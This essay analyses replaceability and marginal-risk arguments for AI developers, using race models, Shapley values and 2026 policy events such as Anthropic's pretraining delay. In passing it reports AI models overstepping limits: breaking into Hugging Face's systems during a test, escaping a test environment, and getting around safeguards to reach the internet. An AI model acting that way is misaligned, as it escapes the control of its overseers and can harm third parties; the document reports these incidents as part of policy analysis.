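In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who has small children, poor health and trouble finding work. An older colleague tells him about a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research, but the colleague answers that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal.

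Glover opens his essay with a scientist in the same field, who admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but adds, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. This scientist thinks taking the job changes nothing. George's colleague makes the stronger claim that taking it would improve the outcome, because George would advance the weapons more slowly than whoever would be hired instead.

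Philosophers call this pre-emption, meaning that one act brings about an outcome that another would otherwise have brought about. It differs from overdetermination, in which the surplus acts also take place. When five cans of solvent kill the pond, the surplus cans still go into the water, whereas the other chemist never joins the laboratory if George does.

How far the excuse goes depends on how likely a replacement is and how much harm the replacement would do. Let *H* be the harm George would do in the job, *H′* the harm his replacement would do, and *r* the probability that the laboratory finds a replacement. Taking the job then adds

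*H* − *r* × *H′*

to the expected harm. If both chemists would do 100 units of harm and *r* is 0.9, George adds 10 units. If the more zealous chemist would do 120 units, George's acceptance reduces the expected harm by 8. But if *r* is only 0.7, it adds 16 units, despite the other chemist's zeal. In this example George needs to be at least 83% sure of being replaced before he can claim to be reducing harm.

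People who give career advice have found that *r* is often lower than it looks. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that some firms, such as the trading company Jane Street, hire everyone who meets their standard rather than filling a fixed number of posts, so each person who turns down an offer leaves the firm with one fewer employee. The career organisation 80,000 Hours once made replaceability one of its main ideas, but Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, withdrew much of that emphasis, partly because skilled jobs often stay empty when a suitable candidate refuses. A complete comparison would also include what the replacement would have done instead. If George takes the job at the weapons laboratory and the zealous chemist joins a poison-gas factory instead, George has prevented less harm than he thinks.

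Bernard Williams objected, without disputing the colleague's prediction, that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what another chemist would do as for what he does himself. In another of Williams's cases, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) sets beside George's, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim shoots one of them. That villager dies whatever Jim does, yet most people still find the decision difficult. Another objection concerns fairness. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover thinks that someone who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others by making them push harder, while a non-voter burdens nobody. A defender of fairness can reply that failing to do one's part is bad even when it burdens nobody. These are objections to premise 3, and people who accept them can think George should refuse the job without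 disputing the numbers in the formula.

### Marginal risk in AI policy

In AI policy, replaceability is usually called marginal risk, the risk that one system or developer adds to what others already pose. The term became common in the debate over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for judging such models by the risk they add to existing technology, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in its 2024 report on open weights. If a model only repeats instructions already available in any library, releasing it adds little danger, however alarming the instructions are.

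A model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, depends on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines, including what people can do without AI, the models available in some past year, and the company's own previous model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they are concerned about companies using a competitor's model as the baseline. They found this baseline, explicitly or implicitly, in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks (companies' own rules for handling dangerous capabilities) published by October 2025. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

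Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained the negligible-contribution argument almost in full. If a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, sets stricter conditions in a section on marginal risk, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would rigorously confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

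Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust the recommended security for a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Meta's February 2025 framework counted a model as a critical risk only if a given catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". That test fails when harm is overdetermined. If two companies each release a model that would enable the same attack, each can truthfully say that the attack would have been possible without its own model, so neither model counts as a critical risk.

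Anthropic has since rewritten its clause and no longer reserves a right to lower fixed safeguards when a rival misbehaves. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still listed as current on 2 December 2026. It separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to commit to doing the latter on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

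The new policy also restricts how Anthropic may use the argument. If the company judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

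Two commitments in the policy could require Anthropic to delay a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. One applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Neither applies when a rival is close behind and careless, which is when the replaceability argument is most tempting. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

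These commitments may soon matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in a filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

Opinions on the rewrite differ. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it will not keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

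Some critics reject marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. They compare a developer to a laboratory whose virus experiments have a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make this acceptable. They also object that a developer can meet any limit on added risk by advancing in smaller steps, each measured against the last, and that judging systems by marginal risk makes it normal for companies not to cooperate.

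The objection about small steps is a good one, but it applies only to comparisons with a moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts marginal assessments with standards fixed at a particular time. Under a fixed standard, ten small steps count as one large one. For its threshold on novel biological weapons, Anthropic similarly suggests comparing a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI of 2023.

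Defenders of marginal reasoning reply that a decision should be judged by what it changes. A company that cannot stop its rivals gains nothing by pretending that it can, and many people who work on advanced AI believe that their work improves the odds of a good outcome. Which side has the better case depends largely on how the risks from different developers combine.

### Three developers and one catastrophe

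Suppose three developers are each 80% likely to build a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and that each has a 90% chance of failing to align it, which means making it pursue the goals its developer intended. The first such system decides the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent later disasters. With one developer, the risk of catastrophe is

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

With two developers, the chance that neither builds the system is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the risk is 0.96 × 0.9 = 86.4%. With three, the risk is 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28%, so the third developer adds 2.88 percentage points.

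One critic of marginal risk had assumed that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk would be only three to ten times smaller than the total. In this example it is 31 times smaller, and the critic conceded that the estimate was too simple. Each developer can treat itself as the third, so the same ratio applies to all of them. Their three marginal effects therefore sum to 8.64 points, and the other 80.64 points are not counted in any developer's marginal effect.

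The Shapley value leaves nothing over. It is a contributor's marginal effect averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Three developers can join in six orders, and each of them comes first in two, second in two and last in two. A developer who comes first adds 72 points, one who comes second adds 14.4 and one who comes last adds 2.88, so each one's Shapley value is

(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3 = 29.76 points.

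The three values sum to 89.28, so the critic's estimate of a third of the total was correct as a Shapley value but not as a marginal effect.

The two figures are useful for different purposes. A developer deciding whether to stop, when the other two will certainly continue, can remove only 2.88 points of risk. The figure of 29.76 would mislead it if it could do more good by staying. But marginal effects are of little use to someone dividing blame or liability after a disaster, because they leave nine-tenths of the harm unassigned. In a legal example from Williams and colleagues, a miner works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine's precautions would have saved the miner, so each mine's marginal effect is zero. Some courts would still hold every company liable. The Shapley value also assigns responsibility to every mine, giving each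 a fifth of the harm because each is the decisive second mine in a fifth of the possible orders.

For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, even 2.88 percentage points of added risk means 230 million expected deaths. This marginal effect looks small only next to the risk the other two have already created, which is another example of Glover's size illusion.

The result also changes completely if the risks combine differently. The second row of the table describes developers who each have a separate 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, as the virus laboratories do. In the last row, all developers use the same technique, which has a 1% chance of being unsafe. If it is unsafe, one developer using it is enough to cause a catastrophe. All figures are in percentage points.

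| How the risks combine | Risk with one developer | With two | With three | Added by the third | Shapley value of each | Sum of the three marginal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system decides | 72 | 86.4 | 89.28 | 2.88 | 29.76 | 8.64 |
| Independent, 1% each | 1 | 1.99 | 2.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2.94 |
| Fully shared, 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

When risks are small and independent, other people's recklessness is almost no excuse for adding to them. A developer who would add 1 percentage point of risk alone adds 0.98 points when two others are already taking the same risk. The risks from the virus laboratories in the critics' example are also small and independent, so we can judge a careless laboratory by the risk it adds and still condemn it as firmly as the critics do. Their example is an objection to assuming, without checking, that risks overlap, but not to asking what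 an act changes.

When developers share the same flaw, the third developer may add no risk. Real AI risks probably lie between the last two rows. Developers use similar methods, so their failures are likely to coincide, but each also has its own security and staff and makes its own mistakes.

### A developer who thinks it is safer

The defence that a new developer improves the odds is George's case again, and the same example can test it. Suppose two developers have a 90% chance of failing at alignment, and a third, with the same 80% chance of building the system, would fail only half the time. Each is equally likely to be first, so with the newcomer the risk is

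0.992 × (⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.5) ≈ 76%,

down from 86.4% without it. The newcomer reduces the risk as long as its own chance of failure is below about 81%. It doesn't have to be safe, only somewhat safer than the developers it might beat.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, another developer may be able to take one's place without building AI as safely.

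The calculation assumes that the other two developers don't change their behavior when the newcomer arrives. It also depends on the newcomer's estimate of its own safety. If a company believes its chance of failure is 70% when it is actually 90%, it will join expecting to make the world safer, but will add 2.88 points of risk.

### The unilateralist's curse

Mistakes of that kind become more likely as more people are in a position to make them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if the step seems beneficial. If the step is in fact harmful and each of *N* members independently has a probability *p* of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

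1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each of ten members has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The most optimistic member decides for the whole group, much as the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win an auction. Armstrong (2016) writes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that auction winners "may have paid too much", since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

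One of their historical examples also illustrates the negligible-contribution argument. In 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt. He reportedly said, "The introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm." Many other people could have released rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The formula also shows that it is a weak argument to say many others *could* do the same. If one of the ten members wrongly decides to go ahead, the chance that at least one of the other nine would do so is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is therefore more likely to be false than true, and this member's act raises the probability of harm from 37% to 100%. The others' inaction is also evidence against the act, because they may have seen something wrong with it.

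This depends on the errors being independent. If all ten always erred together, the harmful step would happen only 5% of the time. But whenever it did, each could truthfully say that the others would have taken it anyway.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat's decision in 1939 shows how hard this can be to apply. He noticed that splitting uranium might cause an explosive chain reaction, and guessed correctly that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. He kept silent at first, but when war broke out he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. This set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated how close Germany was to a bomb, and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs.

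Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Each person could do this by assuming, before acting, that their own estimate is the highest in the group. In their model, the true value of a step varies around zero, and each member's estimate has an error about as large as that variation. A single member should act on any estimate above zero. With two members, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and with four, at least 1. Members who can communicate may do better by pooling their information or voting. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the suspension held until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

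History offers awkward counterexamples, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the United States was doing in Vietnam. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might have done more harm than good in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against them. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. This is a fair point, but it leaves the size of the correction to judgment. The curse matters most for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, since a developer can't recall the copies.

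### What evidence the excuse needs

Replaceability is a sound argument when someone else would do the same thing, about as soon and with at least as much harm, and when a second source of the harm would add little to the first. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence. A list of companies able to build a system doesn't show that any of them would, and if the earliest of them would build it two years later, building it now still makes a difference for those two years.

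Williams and colleagues argue that a developer that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival has none must show three things. The rival's model must be as dangerous as its own, the rival's protections must be weaker, and weakening its own protections must not meaningfully raise the total risk. The first is hard to show because companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Rivals may also keep their safeguards secret, and a company under competitive pressure has a motive to underrate them.

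The last step depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, and a rival developer's unprotected model can already provide it. Relaxing a second model's safeguards adds no risk only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions reliably hold. The terrorist may know only the more famous model, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

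Harm to ordinary users tends to grow with the number of users. If a chatbot without safeguards gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000, a second company that drops its safeguards for 50 million users can expect to endanger 500 more people. The first company's conduct excuses the second only to the extent that those users would otherwise have switched to the first company's chatbot. For loss of control over an AI system, Williams and colleagues expect the risks to at least add up, since a second system with a 1% chance of escaping could roughly double the danger from a first system with the same chance, and escaped systems might help one another.

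The excuse is strongest when applied to protecting models from theft. If anyone can download a model with the same capabilities, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing a company's model, and guarding that model heavily does little for public safety. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies make this comparison with open models for security, but it is less clear whether they may use it for other safeguards. Because the open model is already public, nobody has to predict what a competitor will do. The developer still has to establish that the open model's capabilities match those of its own model, including every capability a thief would want.

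## One laboratory's effect on a race

In the example of three developers, the third adds 2.88 percentage points of risk only if the first two carry on exactly as before, and competitors often don't. A newcomer may frighten them into cutting corners, or they may copy its precautions if those prove easy enough to adopt. The newcomer's decision causes these responses, but the marginal effect leaves them out because it holds everyone else's inputs fixed.

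### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of such responses. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions do not affect that probability.

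μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ = 1, the least capable team can match the most capable one by skipping every precaution while the other takes them all. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins safely when *e* = 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

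Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same *s*. A team that gives up a small amount of precautions, δ, raises its chance of winning by δ/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory worth (1 − *e*)*s* with its own worth *s*, a gain of *es*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by δ. The gain and the loss balance when

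*es*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*ne*).

If μ/(*ne*) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*ne*). The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each take half of the possible precautions, and the risk is 50%. With three teams, each takes a third, and the risk is 67%. If the third team had taken the same precautions as the first two and nobody had reacted, the risk would have stayed at 50%, because every possible winner would have been equally careful. The third team's marginal effect with the others held fixed is therefore zero, and the whole 17-percentage-point increase comes from teams taking fewer precautions in a more crowded race.

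Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give all teams the same motives, but their assumptions also apply to a newcomer that always takes full precautions. If the other two teams kept their precautions at half the maximum, this careful team would win about 4% of the time and lower the risk from 50% to 47.9%. But its presence makes each of the others less likely to win, and a team's precautions reduce the risk only if it wins. The other two therefore cut theirs to about 48% of the maximum, which raises the risk to 49.9% and cancels nearly all the good the careful team would otherwise have done.

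### When another team lowers the risk

The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes precautions of

*s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)),

up to the maximum of 1, so more capable teams are more careful. If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. Call this margin Δ. To overtake a leader who takes precautions *s*, the runner-up can keep at most *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to lose if *es* is no more than Δ, so the leader can safely take precautions of Δ/*e*, again up to 1.

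The table gives the average risk of disaster that follows from these formulas when μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| No capabilities | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 0.1 | 39.4% | 37.5% | 40.5% |
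| Everyone's capability | 0.1 | 9.7% | 14.0% | 21.9% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case, usually by a lot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. But more information doesn't always increase the risk. When enmity is low, teams that know only their own capability run a much higher risk than teams that know everyone's.

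An extra team usually raises the risk, but in the fifth row a third team lowers it from 39.4% to 37.5%. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and when teams know their own capability, a more capable winner takes more precautions. But each team is also slightly less careful because it has more rivals. When μ is 1 or less, the third team lowers the risk if enmity is below 1/7. It can also lower the risk when the teams are complete enemies, if skill matters far more than risk-taking. At μ = 6 and *e* = 1, the risk falls from 3.7% to 3.1%.

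The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that every entrant makes a race more dangerous. It also leaves out much of what AI companies argue about. Teams can gain safety only by giving up speed, so no team can publish a technique that makes its rivals' systems safer. The outcome depends on a single winner, teams can't make agreements, and the model has no dates, so it can't represent the harm of a disaster arriving sooner. Its most useful lesson is that a newcomer may add risk almost entirely through other people's decisions.

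### How a response multiplies an effect

A simpler calculation shows how much responses can matter when nobody knows the competitors' motives. Let *d* be the change that one laboratory makes, and *T* the total change once its rivals have responded. If the rivals' part is a fraction *r* of the total, then

*T* = *d* + *rT*, so *T* = *d* / (1 − *r*).

Suppose a laboratory cuts its spending on training by $10 billion a year. The table shows how far total spending falls.

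| *r* | Multiplier | What rivals do | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | cut $90 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | cut $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 0 | 1 | nothing | $10 billion |
| −0.5 | ⅔ | add $3.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| −4 | ⅕ | add $8 billion | $2 billion |

When *r* is 0.5, the rivals match the first laboratory dollar for dollar, which doubles the effect. When *r* is −0.5, they replace a third of what it withdrew. If they replaced all of it, the total wouldn't change and someone else would have done it anyway, but the formula only approaches that result as *r* becomes more negative. As *r* approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit, and the formula stops being realistic because companies can't cut more than they spend.

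The sign of *r* is hard to predict. A laboratory that slows down leaves customers, engineers and chips for its competitors, which pushes *r* below zero. Slowing down also relieves the pressure on competitors and makes it easier for their staff to argue for caution, which pushes *r* above zero. The sign may even differ between two effects of the same decision. For example, competitors may copy a laboratory's safety measure and still take its customers.

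### Chatbots in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2025

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in a 2023 statement on AI safety that it generally didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic's restraint therefore kept this kind of chatbot from the public for less than a year, and no evidence has emerged that it led OpenAI to wait.

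Restraint may even have come too late to help. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because of rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Claude sped up the race before Anthropic had released it. This is one journalistic account of motives inside a company, and OpenAI had other reasons to launch a product. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an unreleased model has no effect on competitors.

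The response to ChatGPT is much easier to document. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Google had already developed a conversational model, LaMDA, but had been cautious about releasing it. ChatGPT therefore affected the timing of Google's release more than its technical ability. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after explaining that the gap between its model and publicly available models had narrowed.

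Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine one day after Bard, but this is weaker evidence that companies were responding to ChatGPT. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019 and was building the chatbot on a newer OpenAI model, so it would probably have launched something similar anyway.

The same distinction matters for R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with openly available weights. R1 performed about as well on many reasoning tests as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and announced that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI's intention to respond is therefore documented, but its release of a model called o3-mini on 31 January was already planned. Altman had said before R1 appeared that o3-mini was about two weeks away.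 Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a year also predated R1, by more than two weeks.

In both episodes a release prompted rivals to move faster, but no one has documented any response to the one clear case of restraint. This doesn't prove that rivals are less likely to copy restraint. A company has a reason to announce a product it brings forward, but it may never mention that it is waiting because a rival is.

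### A promise that OpenAI matched

Better evidence on restraint came in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. The essay sets out three steps. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The second, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, depends on those companies acting together. The third requires coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

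Altman replied almost immediately, saying on 12 September that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In the formula, a full match between two companies of similar size is *r* = 0.5. Altman's reply is the clearest documented case of one developer's precaution changing what a competitor promised to do, although a promise to admit evaluators doesn't slow anyone down by itself. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that Altman expected the shift towards safety to have downsides, which he thought were worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

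OpenAI had already slowed part of its training before Amodei's essay appeared, so the slowdown was not a response to it. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* describes the measures the company announced on 18 August. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. OpenAI acted after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Tests had also indicated that a forthcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, likewise attributes the pause to a model's escape from its test environment.

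The influence ran partly the other way. Amodei wants to slow down partly because of the Hugging Face incident, which he thinks every frontier company should act as if it had experienced itself, and partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry. Pressure from employees may also have affected several companies at once. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* covers a letter in which staff at the leading laboratories called for the ability to pace AI development. It also quotes OpenAI's statement on the letter that development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. When two companies react to the same accident or to the same pressure from employees, their moves coincide even though neither company caused the other's.

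The US government's reaction was mixed. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China, and describes Congress as divided and inactive. But according to Amodei, a later White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. The administration was evidently more willing to accept inspection than delay, though the accord's resemblance to Anthropic's proposal doesn't establish that the proposal led to the accord.

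### Six weeks that became three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

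Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length could halve a company's three-month lead. But the delay's effect on a company's lead is different from its effect on when AI becomes dangerous.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the second using its model for forecasting when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating AI research. In the model, AI systems gradually take over AI research, so better systems help produce still better ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that delaying the run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, and the run can use whatever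 the researchers learn before it starts.

The same model gives a larger effect for another measure that Amodei announced as an experiment. For 14 days after training an AI model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The table compares this with the longer waiting period that Amodei proposes for legislation. All the results are medians of wide distributions.

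| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the acceleration of AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Each time a company trains a new model, a waiting period keeps that model out of research for a while, so the effects build up, whereas the six-week delay happens only once. The modelling of the longer period generously assumes that every small improvement in a model is subject to the wait.

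Lifland gives the two to three days as the effect of one delayed run, without counting rivals who copy or exploit the delay, so the figure is best treated as *d*, the change before any response. If rivals only copied the delay, the total would be four to six days with *r* = 0.5 and 20 to 30 days with *r* = 0.9, still less than the original six weeks.

Anthropic's announcement could also affect legislation. Suppose it makes a law with a 60-to-90-day waiting period four percentage points more likely. If such a law postpones fully automated AI research by about 60 days, the announcement adds 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 days in expectation, roughly what the delay itself achieves. Nobody has measured this political effect, and it could be zero or negative, but an estimate that covers only the training run could miss the larger part of Anthropic's effect.

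So far the reactions offer little sign of a matching delay. Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also defended competition as a source of progress and choice. Lotz mentions that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to gain internet access. This again came before Anthropic's announcement and had a separate cause. Five days is too short to judge how competitors or legislators will respond to a delay that runs into January.

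Some observers doubt that the delay matters much even for Anthropic. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training, as it might have done anyway. If so, even *d* is close to zero. Others replied that moving so many researchers is costly, and that an employee would probably expose a sham. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, so it could delay one run and still be moving much faster than it was.

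Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the 14-day waiting period is too short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 when the driver should stop. After reading Amodei's new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and its most dangerous stage, which would make the total wait 12 weeks.

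### The case for taking part

Anthropic's founders expected their company to add to competition, but thought it would do enough good to make up for this. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", and says it doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The company tries to show "by example that responsible practices are possible" and to use market pressure to spread them. Other developers can adopt its published safety techniques, and its reports on risk are meant to improve public oversight.

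The most specific mechanism Amodei describes is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has direct experience of *r*, but he also has a strong interest in this claim about it being true. He does not list the practices that spread or the companies that adopted them. OpenAI's promise on evaluators is better evidence because it is public and dated.

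Amodei says the strategy works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this concession is the central problem. He writes that by racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, Anthropic "induces others both to race to superintelligence, and to 'the top'". He considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate, so getting everyone to adopt them would not make up for a faster race. He mostly likes the recruitment mechanism, but worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits value.

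In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. He agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic "is currently winning that AI race" and preparing to sell its shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. A slowdown that affected all companies equally would also tend to preserve the leader's position, which gives Anthropic a selfish reason to propose one. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Anthropic puts its lead at risk if it delays only its own training.

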